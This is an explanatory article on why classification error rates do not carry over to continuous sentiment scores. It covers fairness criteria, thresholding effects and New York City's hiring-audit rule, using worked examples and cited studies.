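# Why false positive and false negative rates do not carry over to continuous sentiment scores, and what is measured instead

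## What do accuracy, false positive rate and false negative rate compare, and what is a sentiment score?

Sentiment analysis is the automatic rating of texts by how positive or negative they are. Companies use it on product reviews and customer messages, and pollsters on social media posts to gauge opinion. If a system rates texts by or about some groups of people differently from texts by or about others, this can affect who gets help first or what an organisation believes the public thinks. Researchers look for such differences with group-fairness metrics, statistics that they compute separately for each group and then compare.

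Most of these metrics come from work on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. *fairmetrics* (Smith, Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) presents a software package that computes many of them. The package handles only two-class predictions, a restriction the paper describes as standard practice in the fairness literature. Many sentiment systems instead output a number on a continuous scale, and error rates do not carry over to these scores.

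### Counting right and wrong predictions

A classifier assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a hypothetical classifier might label forty restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Human readers have determined the true class of each review. Younger customers wrote twenty of the reviews, and older customers wrote the other twenty.

| | Younger, truly positive | Younger, truly negative | Older, truly positive | Older, truly negative |
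|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted positive | 8 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Predicted negative | 2 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases in which the predicted class matches the true one. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the classifier calls positive, and the false negative rate is the share of truly positive cases that it calls negative.

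| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (8 + 8) / 20 = 0.80 | (4 + 9) / 20 = 0.65 |
| False positive rate | 2 / 10 = 0.20 | 6 / 15 = 0.40 |
| False negative rate | 2 / 10 = 0.20 | 1 / 5 = 0.20 |
| Share predicted positive | 10 / 20 = 0.50 | 10 / 20 = 0.50 |

The false positive rate is the share of truly negative reviews that are labeled positive. For older customers, that is six out of fifteen, or 0.40. Dividing the same six reviews by the ten labeled positive gives 0.60, which is the false discovery rate. *Aequitas*, a toolkit for fairness audits (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), lists the two rates separately. Computing the false positive rate requires first knowing which cases are truly negative.

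Accuracy can also be misleading. A classifier that labeled every older customer's review negative would be right 15 times out of 20. Its accuracy of 0.75 would be higher than the 0.65 above, but it would be useless. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) make the same point in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, with a classifier that always predicts no fatal traffic accident.

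Three widely used fairness metrics can be calculated from the counts. Demographic parity holds when the classifier gives the positive label to the same share of each group, and it holds here because both shares are 0.50. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the other two. Equal opportunity holds when truly positive cases have the same chance of a positive label in each group, which means the false negative rates match. It also holds here, since both rates are 0.20. Equalized odds requires the false positive rates to match as well, and the classifier fails it because those rates are 0.20 and 0.40.

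So one set of forty labels passes two fairness tests and fails another. The failure matters because a complaint from an older customer is twice as likely to be labeled positive. Demographic parity misses this because it compares only the percentage accepted in each group. As Hardt and colleagues point out, following earlier critics, a decision maker can satisfy it by accepting qualified people in one group and unqualified people in another, as long as the percentages match. They also object that demographic parity can rule out a perfect classifier, which equalized odds always permits. Here, half of the younger customers' reviews are truly positive but only a quarter of the older customers' are, so a classifier with no errors would violate demographic parity.

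Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, work through a similar table for loans to an "orange" and a "blue" group, in which all three metrics fail. (Anyone checking the sums should know that their text swaps the two false positive rates. By their own counts the rate is 0.4 for orange and 0.2 for blue.)

### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Barocas and colleagues reduce dozens of proposed metrics to three conditions. In these conditions, R is the system's output, Y is the truth and A is the group. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and | means "given".

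- Independence, R ⊥ A: the output has the same distribution in every group.
- Separation, R ⊥ A | Y: among texts with the same true sentiment, the output has the same distribution in every group.
- Sufficiency, Y ⊥ A | R: among texts with the same output, the true sentiment has the same distribution in every group.

With two classes, independence is demographic parity, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b), where Ŷ is the predicted class and 1 means positive. Separation is equalized odds, which requires P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b) for both y = 0 and y = 1. These probabilities are the false positive rates when y = 0 and the true positive rates (one minus the false negative rates) when y = 1. Equal opportunity requires only the y = 1 equality.

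Sufficiency turns the question round and starts from the label. Of the ten younger customers' reviews with a positive label, eight deserve it. Of the ten older customers' reviews with that label, four do. A restaurant owner who sees "positive" should therefore trust it less when the customer is older, and sufficiency fails. (Calibration is a close relative of this condition.)

Separation is perhaps the closest of the three to what people mean when they complain about a sentiment system. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) gives the example of a customer support system that puts an angry man's call ahead of an equally angry woman's. The callers' true level of anger is the same, but their priority differs by gender.

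Critics of separation object that when positive cases are more common in one group than in another, even the best achievable predictor will generally have different error rates in the two, so equalizing the rates can mean making predictions worse for some people. Barocas and colleagues answer that unequal error rates show whom the mistakes harm, and that publishing the rates gives the system's owner a reason to collect better data. They concede that separation does no good if the "truth" in the data is itself unjust. This matters more for sentiment than for loan repayments, because the truth about sentiment is an annotator's reading of a text.

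None of the three conditions mentions classes, so they still apply on a continuous scale, but they can no longer be translated into false positive and false negative rates. Hardt and colleagues remark that their definition of equalized odds covers continuous targets, though most of their paper deals with the two-class case.

### Four kinds of number called a sentiment score

Fairness auditors already work with continuous scores. Saleiro and colleagues distinguish a score, which can be any number from 0 to 1, from the decision based on it and from the true outcome. In their toolkit, the decision and the true outcome are each 0 or 1. Whether a sentiment system fits this scheme depends on the kind of score it produces, and at least four kinds are in common use.

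One kind of sentiment score is a regression value, a direct estimate of how positive a text is. Mohammad, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues (2018) ran a competition, *SemEval-2018 Task 1*, in which systems had to place tweets on a scale from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). To get the true values, the organisers showed annotators four tweets at a time and asked which was the most positive and which the least, rather than asking for numbers, because people use rating scales inconsistently. A tweet's score is the share of times annotators picked it as most positive minus the share of times they picked it as least positive, converted to the 0-to-1 scale. For example, a tweet picked as most positive in half of its appearances and as least positive in a quarter gets 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is 0.625 on the 0-to-1 scale.

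These values are quite stable. When the organisers split the English annotations at random into two halves and scored the tweets separately from each half, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.92. The scores are also relative, since a tweet's score depends on the tweets it appeared beside. The organisers ranked the competing systems by Pearson correlation, which measures how closely predicted and true scores follow a straight line and doesn't count individual tweets as right or wrong. The best English system reached 0.873 and the median one 0.784. For a separate task, the organisers divided the tweets into seven classes, from "very negative" to "very positive", by reading down the list of tweets ordered by score and using their judgement to agree on where to cut it.

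Star ratings are coarser than continuous scores. NLP Town's *bert-base-multilingual-uncased-sentiment* predicts how many stars, from one to five, a reviewer gave a product. On 5,000 English reviews, it predicted the exact number 67% of the time and came within one star 95% of the time. So out of every 100 reviews, it got 33 wrong, 28 of them by a single star. The developers report both figures, which seems right because predicting four stars for a five-star review is a smaller mistake than predicting one.

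A third kind of score is a classifier's probability for the class "positive". Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2* describes a two-class model of this type, which picks the right class for 91.3% of its test sentences. Its probability runs from 0 to 1 and looks like a regression value, but it expresses how strongly the model favours the positive class, so a mild but unmistakable compliment can score close to 1. This is the only kind of score that fits the scheme in *Aequitas* unchanged, because the correct answer for each text is a label, either positive or negative.

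Word-list scores are the simplest to trace. VADER, a word-list tool, adds up the sentiment values that its list assigns to the words of a sentence, adjusts them by a set of rules, and scales the total to between −1 and +1, according to its documentation, *About the Scoring*. The documentation gives typical cut-offs of 0.5 and above for positive and −0.5 and below for negative. Adding one to a score and halving the result converts it to the 0-to-1 scale, where the cut-offs become 0.75 and 0.25.

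On that common scale, a text's sentiment score is the number a system gives it, and its true score is the value human annotators gave it. Error rates are hardest to apply to regression values, where both scores are continuous.

### Texts about a group and texts by a group

People use "biased sentiment analysis" to describe two different faults. A system may give a text a different score because of whom the text mentions, or it may score texts less accurately because of who wrote them. A system can have either fault without the other, and detecting each requires different data.

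In an example from Hugging Face, a model gives "This film was filmed in France" a 0.89 probability of being positive, but the probability is 0.08 when the country is Afghanistan. Two sentences like these, identical except for the word that marks the group, are called a counterfactual pair. Kiritchenko and Mohammad built a corpus of 8,640 short sentences from which researchers can draw many such pairs, such as "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated". The corpus contains no true scores, but researchers can test a model without them because both sentences in a pair should get the same score, whatever the right score is.

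This fault harms the people being discussed, who may not have written any of the texts. Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, give the example of automated opinion polling. If a system gives texts lower scores for mentioning old age, a poll that uses it may overstate public hostility to Medicare or Social Security, the American health and pension programmes for older people.

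The fault with authors is harder to test, because people in different groups write different texts. A lower average score for one group might be an error, or the group might have written gloomier texts. Only true scores can settle which. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared emotion detection on Los Angeles tweets in African American Vernacular English and General American English. Annotators labeled 875 tweets for seven emotions. For the tweets richest in African American Vernacular English, the true labels came only from African American annotators who speak it. SpanEmo, a popular emotion model, found anger in 60% of the vernacular tweets that these annotators had read as free of anger, compared with 25% for General American English. These are false positive rates, where "positive" refers to the class under study, here anger, and not to pleasant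 sentiment.

The researchers also compared SpanEmo's predictions with census data and found more predicted anger in neighbourhoods with a larger share of African American residents (a correlation of 0.27). That comparison uses no true labels, so on its own it shows only a failure of independence, which could reflect a real difference in what people tweeted. The labelled tweets make error the more likely explanation. There are few of them, and only three annotators spoke the dialect, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but these limits would not easily explain a gap of 35 points. The researchers also identified dialect from features of the text, which is an imperfect guide to who the author is. Dorn and colleagues note that emotion detection is already used in mental health and hiring, where a false reading of anger could count against the patient or applicant who wrote the text.

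### Eight texts with invented scores

The example below uses invented data and is small enough that readers can check the fairness statistics on continuous scores by hand. Groups A and B have four texts each. The groups can represent the people who wrote the texts or the people the texts mention, since the arithmetic is the same. Scores run from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive).

| True score | Sentiment score, group A | Sentiment score, group B |
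|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

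## Why do these rates need discrete outputs and discrete truths?

The false positive rate for a group a is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a). In *Comparative Separation*, Xi, Capak and colleagues (2026) estimate it by dividing one count by another, which for the older customers' restaurant reviews meant dividing 6 by 15.

This division makes sense only under certain conditions:

- Every prediction falls into a class.
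- Every truth falls into a class, so that there is a set of truly negative texts to count.
- One of the classes counts as "positive".
- Every error of the same kind counts the same, however large it is.
- Every text has a true label.

The forty restaurant reviews met all of these conditions. When a system outputs regression values and annotators score texts on a continuous scale, the only condition that can still hold is that every text has a true value. In many bias tests, that condition doesn't hold either.

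### An exact match has probability zero

Accuracy is the clearest example. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) defines equal accuracy as P(Ŷ = Y | A = a) being equal across groups. If a continuous score R replaces the predicted class Ŷ, a prediction is correct only when its error, R − Y, is exactly zero. If the error varies continuously, the probability that it falls in an interval is the area under its density curve over that interval. A single point has no width, so the area above it, and therefore the probability of a correct prediction, is zero.

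Accuracy is therefore zero in every group, so the groups count as equal even if the system overrates one group's texts by about 0.01 and another's by about 0.60. The only exception is a scorer that reproduces the true scores exactly, which has an accuracy of 1. Even a scorer that always misses by a millionth has an accuracy of 0.

In the eight-text example, no sentiment score equals its true score, so accuracy is 0/4 in both group A and group B. Real data will contain some exact matches, since computers round numbers and a limited number of annotations can produce only so many different true scores. But the number of matches depends largely on how many decimals someone chose to keep.

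If near misses count as correct, which group the system appears to serve better depends on the tolerance, and the data give no basis for choosing one. If a score within 0.06 of the truth counts as correct, group A has no correct scores and group B has two. If the tolerance is 0.16, group A has three and group B still has two.

### There is no set of truly negative texts

The false positive rate's denominator is also a problem. If "truly negative" means a true score of exactly 0, none of the eight texts qualifies, and the rate is 0/0, which is undefined. If it means some other exact value, such as 0.25, each group has one such text, but only because the example gives both groups the same true scores. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) points out that in real regression data, the same value may not occur even twice.

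"Truly negative" could also mean that a text's true score is below some cut-off, but then whoever picks the cut-off decides which texts count as negative. With a cut-off of 0.5, all eight texts are truly negative, and with 0.3 only four are. The same problem arises when a system outputs labels instead of scores but annotators rated the texts on a continuous scale. An auditor can still check demographic parity by counting how many texts in each group got a positive label, but can't tell how many of those labels were wrong without choosing a cut-off.

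The word "positive" is also hard to apply to sentiment scores. Hardt and colleagues treat the positive class as the advantaged outcome, such as getting a loan, so their equal opportunity criterion applies only to people who deserve that outcome. For sentiment, the advantaged end of the scale depends on the use. A support desk that answers the angriest messages first favours texts with low scores, while a shop that displays its most flattering reviews favours texts with high scores. In neither case is there a point on the scale where the advantage begins.

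This difficulty already arises with three classes. Grazioso and colleagues conclude that equal opportunity has no general version beyond two classes, so they use two conditions instead. Diagonal equality requires texts of each true class to have the same chance of a correct label in every group. Off-diagonal equality requires each particular mistake, such as calling a neutral text negative, to be equally likely in every group. Neither condition can be tested on continuous scores by comparing counts, because a correct label would again require an exact match and there are infinitely many possible mistakes.

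### Counts ignore the size of an error

In the eight-text example, the model gives one text in group B a score of 0.20 when the true score is 0.25, and another a score of 0.56 when the true score is 0.35. A count of errors treats these two mistakes the same. With two classes, counting errors this way loses no information, because the only mistake possible on a negative text is to call it positive. On a five-star scale, a five-star review can get any of four wrong ratings, and a count doesn't distinguish between them.

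Star ratings are an intermediate case. Predictions and truths both fall into classes, so exact matches happen and auditors can count them. The usual way to get false positive and false negative rates is to take one class at a time and lump all the others together, which is known as one-against-the-rest. Suppose that younger and older customers each wrote 100 reviews that truly deserve five stars, and a system rates them like this:

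| Predicted stars | Younger customers | Older customers |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 80 | 80 |
| Four | 20 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 20 |

For the class "five stars", the false negative rate is 0.20 in both groups, yet the system takes an average of 0.2 stars off the younger customers' reviews and 0.8 stars off the older customers'. Grazioso and colleagues object to one-against-the-rest rates because merging the remaining classes hides which mistakes each group suffers. An auditor who also computed the false positive rate for "one star" would see a difference between the groups, but it would be diluted because the denominator would include every review that truly deserves two to five stars.

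Off-diagonal equality does better here because it compares the groups on each type of mistake separately. The largest difference is 0.20, both for calling a five-star review four stars and for calling it one star. But this measure also ignores the order of the stars, because these formulas treat the classes only as names, so "four" is no closer to "five" than "one" is. If the older customers' twenty misjudged reviews had received three stars instead of one, their average loss would have halved to 0.4 stars, but the largest difference would still be 0.20.

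### Probabilities checked against yes-or-no truths

Error rates are much easier to define when only the prediction is continuous. The sentences used to test a two-class sentiment model have true labels, so we know which ones are negative, and a threshold turns each score into a predicted class.

Charpentier (2022), in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*, illustrates this with a risk score for borrowers, where "positive" means that the borrower defaults. He plots the scores of people who defaulted and people who did not as separate curves. At a threshold of 0.6, about 66.3% of defaulters score above the threshold, which is the true positive rate, and about 9.6% of non-defaulters do, which is the false positive rate. A different threshold would give different rates.

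With a yes-or-no truth, an auditor can test separation before anyone picks a threshold. Separation holds if the truly negative texts have the same distribution of scores in every group, and the truly positive texts do too. Hardt and colleagues note that every threshold then gives the groups equal error rates. The test needs only two comparisons, and each can draw on hundreds of texts. A continuous truth removes this advantage because it spreads those texts across hundreds of different true scores.

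### Texts with no true score

All of this assumes that someone has rated the texts. Sentences that researchers generate from templates to test for bias usually come without ratings, as in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's corpus. No error rate can be computed on such sentences, because even if a threshold turned a system's scores into predicted labels, there would be no true labels to check them against. Researchers can only compare the scores with one another. Auditors of hiring software are often in the same position. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) analyse the bias audits that New York City requires for such software. They only compare groups' scores, because they don't assume that anyone knows which candidates deserved a high one.

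Annotators could rate the missing texts, but Xi and colleagues point out that ratings are expensive and, for subjective matters, unreliable. They suggest asking people which of two items ranks higher instead. They prove that, with two classes, separation on such comparisons is equivalent to ordinary separation, though it requires about twice as many pairs as single labels. The comparisons can also be used for continuous scores, but the proof doesn't extend to that case.

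### The criteria still apply, but the counts no longer test them

Independence, separation and sufficiency are criteria for how scores, truths and groups are related. Auditors compute false positive rates to test one of these criteria, separation. With two classes, the distinction between the criterion and its test hardly matters, because separation holds exactly when the false positive and false negative rates match across groups. Separation means the same thing on a continuous scale, but these rates can no longer be used to test it.

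Separation for continuous scores is the condition

P(R ≤ r | Y = y, A = a) = P(R ≤ r | Y = y, A = b) for every score r and every true score y.

Conditioning on an exact true score y is well defined even though that score has probability zero, because it can be done with densities. Among group a's texts with true score y, the density of scores r is f(r, y | a) / f(y | a), the joint density of the two scores divided by the density of the true score. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) likewise defines independence for any event that a prediction might fall into, with the two-class equation as a special case.

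An auditor has to estimate more when scores and truths are continuous. Hardt and colleagues note that with two classes and two groups, eight numbers are enough, one for the share of cases with each combination of prediction, truth and group. A sample of ordinary size is enough to estimate these well. The continuous condition contains an equation for every pair of predicted score r and true value y.

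*Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* (Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan, 2020) gives this as the reason fairness measures for classifiers are hard to extend to regression. For a classifier, auditors read the conditional probabilities off a table of predicted and true classes for each group. For a regression model, those probabilities become conditional densities, such as the density of overcharging a customer by a certain amount. Auditors must either assume a mathematical shape for the densities, which may be wrong, or estimate them from the data by smoothing, which takes a lot of data.

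Suppose an audit has 500 texts in each group. If the truth has two equally common classes, each group has 250 truly negative texts. If the true false positive rate is 0.10 in both groups, the estimated difference between them has a standard error of about 0.027. If the true scores are instead continuous and evenly spread, and the auditor sorts them into ten bins, each bin holds 50 texts per group. For a share of 0.10 within a bin, the standard error of the difference between groups rises to about 0.06, more than half of the share itself. With a hundred bins, each bin holds five texts per group.

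Wider bins contain more texts but create a different error. In a bin covering true scores from 0.2 to 0.4, one group's texts may cluster near 0.2 and the other's near 0.4. Even a perfect scorer would then give the two groups different scores within the bin, and the auditor would wrongly report a violation of separation.

Independence mostly avoids this problem because it doesn't condition on the truth, so all 500 texts in a group help to estimate its one distribution of scores. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes a simple way to test it. For sentiment, the auditor shuffles the group labels among the texts many times and checks whether the real labels produce a larger difference between the groups' scores than the shuffled ones usually do. To test separation, the auditor can shuffle labels only among texts with the same true score,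 which works if the truth has two classes. If every text has a different true score, there is nothing to shuffle, and the test can never find a violation. Sufficiency has the same problem with predicted scores, because it compares texts that got the same score from the system.

A better test can't fully remove the obstacle. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) proved that when the variables are continuous, if a test raises a false alarm at most, say, 5% of the time whatever the data look like, it also detects any real violation at most 5% of the time. It is therefore no better than raising the alarm at random. A group label is not continuous, but Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the difficulty arises whenever the variable held fixed, here the true score, isn't discrete.

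In *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) explain why with a deliberately odd example, in which two quantities each depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third. Anyone who reads the third quantity to fewer decimals will find the other two related even after allowing for it, although its full value explains the relation completely. The same problem would arise for sentiment only if remote decimals of the true score influenced both which group a text belongs to and what score the system gives it, which nobody expects. The paper attributes the frequent false alarms of popular tests to errors in estimating how each quantity depends on the one held fixed, not to cases like this.

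Separation can still be measured despite the theorem, but auditors must assume something. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) lists the usual assumptions. The most natural one for sentiment is smoothness, which means that a system treats texts with true scores of 0.30 and 0.31 in nearly the same way, so an auditor can pool them. This seems safe to assume for most sentiment systems, but it doesn't establish how far apart two true scores can be before pooling misleads. Sutherland (2026) shows in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* that, even without assuming smoothness, there are tests that will eventually detect every violation above a size chosen in advance, while keeping false alarms rare once there is enough data. How much data is enough depends on the unknown distribution.

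### Averages lose information

Many researchers avoid densities by comparing averages. For separation, *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) gives the condition that texts with the same true score should have the same mean predicted score in each group, or E(R | Y = y, A = a) = E(R | Y = y, A = b). With two classes, comparing averages is as good as applying the full criterion. Filippi and colleagues point out that if predictions are always 0 or 1, their mean is the share of ones, so equal means guarantee equal distributions. Continuous scores can have equal means but different distributions. Charpentier therefore distinguishes "strong" demographic parity, where the whole distributions match, from "weak" demographic parity, where only the means match.

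Steinberg and colleagues warn that averages can miss harmful differences, such as one group's scores varying more than another's. Suppose a company receives many messages with a true score of 0.5. Its system scores every such message from one group at 0.5, but scores half of the other group's at 0.2 and half at 0.8. The means are equal, so the test on averages detects no difference. But if staff answer every message below 0.3 at once and leave those above 0.7 until last, all of the second group's messages are answered either too early or too late for their true score.

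Using averages still requires holding the true score fixed. To estimate the mean predicted score for texts with a true score of 0.35, an auditor still has to include texts with nearby true scores, although estimating a mean takes fewer texts than estimating a whole distribution. Xi and Yu (2025) report in *FairReweighing* that researchers have not yet agreed on how to define fairness metrics for regression.

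## What happens if a threshold turns the scores into classes?

Auditors who want error rates for continuous scores can choose a threshold and count every text that scores above it as positive. Any fairness toolkit for classifiers can then compute a false positive rate. But which group the system appears to treat worse can depend on the threshold.

### Three thresholds, three answers

Suppose a text in the eight-text example counts as truly positive only if its true score is above 0.5. None of the texts qualifies, so all eight are truly negative, and every text the system classifies as positive is a false positive. The auditor keeps these true classes fixed and tries three thresholds on the system's scores.

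| Threshold | Group A scores above it | Group A false positive rate | Group B scores above it | Group B false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 1/4 | 0.56, 0.62 | 2/4 |
| 0.45 | 0.48, 0.52 | 2/4 | 0.56, 0.62 | 2/4 |
| 0.40 | 0.42, 0.48, 0.52 | 3/4 | 0.56, 0.62 | 2/4 |

At a threshold of 0.50, group B has twice the false positive rate of group A. With the same model and scores, the rates are equal at a threshold of 0.45, and group A has the higher rate at 0.40.

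None of these thresholds is clearly wrong. The middle of the scale is a natural choice, but a system may not give neutral texts a score of 0.50. An auditor who counted only scores above 0.75 as positive would find both rates to be zero.

The answer changes because the two groups' scores have different shapes. Group A's scores all lie between 0.30 and 0.52, so a small change to the threshold within that range can reclassify a text. Group B has two low scores and two high ones, with none between 0.20 and 0.56, so its rate is 2/4 for any threshold in that gap. If one group had the larger share of scores above every threshold, changing the threshold could change the size of the difference but not its direction. In a sample this small, reclassifying one text changes its group's rate by 0.25. With more texts the rates would change more smoothly, but the direction could still reverse if the underlying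 distributions had these shapes.

Thresholding also discards the size of each error. With a threshold of 0.50, the only false positive in group A is a text with a true score of 0.45 that the system scored 0.52. This is the smallest of group A's four errors. The largest is on a text with a true score of 0.25 that the system scored 0.42, which counts as correct because both scores are below the threshold.

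The auditor also had to choose a cut-off for the true scores, and this choice matters just as much. With the system's threshold at 0.45 and the cut-off for the true scores at 0.5, each group has two false positives, the texts with true scores of 0.35 and 0.45. If the auditor lowers the cut-off to 0.3, these texts count as truly positive and all four errors disappear. The system then appears perfect for both groups, although it still overrates one of group B's texts by 0.21.

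A threshold can also make a difference between groups harder to detect. Suppose two groups' scores follow normal distributions (bell curves) of equal width whose centres are slightly apart. An auditor who compares the shares of texts above the median needs about 1.6 times as many texts to detect the difference as one who compares the means. If only a tenth of the texts exceed the threshold, the ratio rises to about 2.9.

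### New York City's rule for scored job candidates

New York City regulators had to choose between comparing mean scores and applying a threshold when they wrote rules for hiring software. Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in November 2021, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Some of these tools select or reject candidates, while others give each candidate a score.

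For tools that select candidates, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing the share of the group that advances by the highest share for any group. The law sets no minimum ratio, but Filippi and colleagues note that recruiters commonly use the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination.

The city's first draft, in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), proposed a different calculation for scored candidates, in which auditors divide each group's average score by the average of the highest-scoring group. In the draft's example, which used invented scores for "culture fit", Hispanic women averaged 47 and the highest-scoring groups averaged 86, so the impact ratio for Hispanic women was 47/86, or about 0.55.

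A ratio of averages depends on where zero falls on the scale. In the eight-text example, group A's mean score is 0.43 and group B's is 0.37, so the B-to-A ratio is 0.86. On a scale from −1 to +1, the same scores average −0.14 and −0.26, and the ratio is 1.86. Tests of mean difference avoid this problem because they subtract the means.

The department replaced the calculation in December 2022, after public comments on the draft, and kept the new one in the final rule. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule*, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. The impact ratio is that share divided by the highest group's share. In the notice's hypothetical example, 54.3% of 92 men and 44.7% of 76 women score above the median, so the ratio for women is 0.82.

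The adopted rule therefore applies a threshold, and the data determine where it falls. Neither version involves a true score, so both test independence and say nothing about errors. (In the eight-text example, the share of a group above a threshold equals its false positive rate, but only because every text there is truly negative.)

The eight texts pass both versions of the rule. The ratio of averages is 0.86, which is above four-fifths. The adopted rule gives a ratio of 1.00, because half of each group scores above 0.45, the median of the eight scores. But an employer with a cut-off of 0.50 would pass group A at half the rate of group B, and one with a cut-off of 0.40 would pass group B at two-thirds the rate of group A. Both ratios fail the four-fifths rule, the first to the disadvantage of group A and the second to the disadvantage of group B.

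### Evidence that the median can mislead

Filippi and colleagues criticise both versions on these grounds. In one of their examples, two groups' scores follow normal distributions with a mean of 50 but different spreads. The groups have the same mean and median, so both versions give a ratio of 1 whatever the spreads. If the standard deviations are 6 and 14, about 95% of the narrow group and 76% of the wide group pass a cut-off of 40, while about 5% and 24% pass a cut-off of 60.

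Another of their examples is closer to what employers may worry about. The weaker candidates in both groups have similar scores, but one group's stronger candidates cluster around 70 and the other's around 80. The median is near 50, so about half of each group lies above it, but when the clusters are tight, an employer who interviews only the top tenth of candidates will draw almost entirely from the second group.

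The researchers also tested the rule on real data from a recruitment company, covering 77,460 candidates. The company had ten models that scored candidates from 0 to 100, and it divided the candidates at a score of 50. The researchers compared gender and ethnic groups for each model, which made 20 settings, and checked whether the median and the company's cut-off gave the same result under the four-fifths rule. The results differed in four settings. The table gives the impact ratios for the group whose result differed.

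| Model | Group | Ratio of means | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the real cut-off of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | 0.862 | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| 2 | Asian | 0.931 | 0.799 | 0.912 |
| 3 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.893 | 0.852 | 0.746 |
| 5 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.903 | 0.879 | 0.775 |

Filippi and colleagues describe these as four cases of masked bias, but the median hid a disparity at the real cut-off in only three of them. For model 2, the disparity appeared at the median but not at the real cut-off. The disagreement for model 1 is tiny, since 0.800 and 0.786 fall on either side of an arbitrary line. Models 3 and 5 are more convincing, with differences of about 0.10 between the two ratios. In the other 16 settings, the median gave the same result as the real cut-off. That is a fairly good record, but this company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale, where the median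 is most likely to be a good substitute. An employer who accepts only scores above 80 could easily see larger disagreements.

The city's original proposal, the ratio of means, did worse because it never fell below 0.8 in any of the four settings. For model 3, Black candidates had a ratio of 0.72 at the median and 0.70 at the real cut-off, but their ratio of means was 0.84.

All four researchers worked for Holistic AI, a London company that audits hiring software under this law. The company could profit if the law required more elaborate audits, so their recommendations call for some caution. But readers can check the examples with normal distributions themselves, and researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities have since made the same objection to the median. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits that employers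 and software vendors published between July 2023 and November 2024. (Holistic AI produced a fifth of the reports containing them.) Gerchick and colleagues call the median unrealistic because employers set their own thresholds. The rule also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so the published ratio may not describe what happens at any one employer.

Some of the reports gave results for the same tool at several selection thresholds. Gerchick and colleagues found that groups' selection rates sometimes differed between thresholds and sometimes did not. They recommend that auditors measure disparities at every point in the distribution of scores, and suggest that the law could require them to document the thresholds employers use.

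The median still has advantages as a threshold. A regulator can't know every employer's cut-off in advance, and a threshold determined by the data leaves an auditor less room to pick a flattering one. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier work on "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors select the data or models that make the results look best. Letting auditors choose the threshold freely would give them another way to do this.

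The median rule still appears to be in force. The department's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, links to a single rule and lists no amendment. In November 2026, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale, named proposed department rules on hidden fees and AI chatbots and advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of the hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

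### Sentiment ratings compressed into two or three classes

In sentiment analysis, the threshold is often less visible because the classifier applies it automatically. A two-class model computes the probability that a text is positive and outputs "positive" if the probability is above 0.5. A fairness metric can use either the probabilities or the predicted classes.

Metrics based on predicted classes can miss a large shift in the scores and count a trivial one, so they can give different results from metrics based on the scores themselves. With a threshold of 0.5, a name that lowers a sentence's probability from 0.95 to 0.60 changes neither the predicted class nor the error rates. A name that lowers it from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the class and may change the error rates.

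Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and fitted 22 fairness metrics into a common framework. Each metric summarises a system's behaviour on each group's texts, for example by a false negative rate or the whole set of probabilities, and then compares the summaries. Of the 16 metrics that compare groups of texts, 13 used predicted classes. The other six metrics compare versions of the same sentence with different group words, and all used probabilities.

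Czarnowska and colleagues trained two sentiment classifiers on tweets from the SemEval-2018 competition, which used seven sentiment classes. For both classifiers, they merged the positive classes into one and the negative classes into another. They removed the neutral tweets for the first classifier and kept "neutral" as a third class for the second. The merged training labels no longer distinguished a mildly pleased tweet from an ecstatic one. The two-class model classified 90% of the competition's development tweets correctly, and the three-class model 73%.

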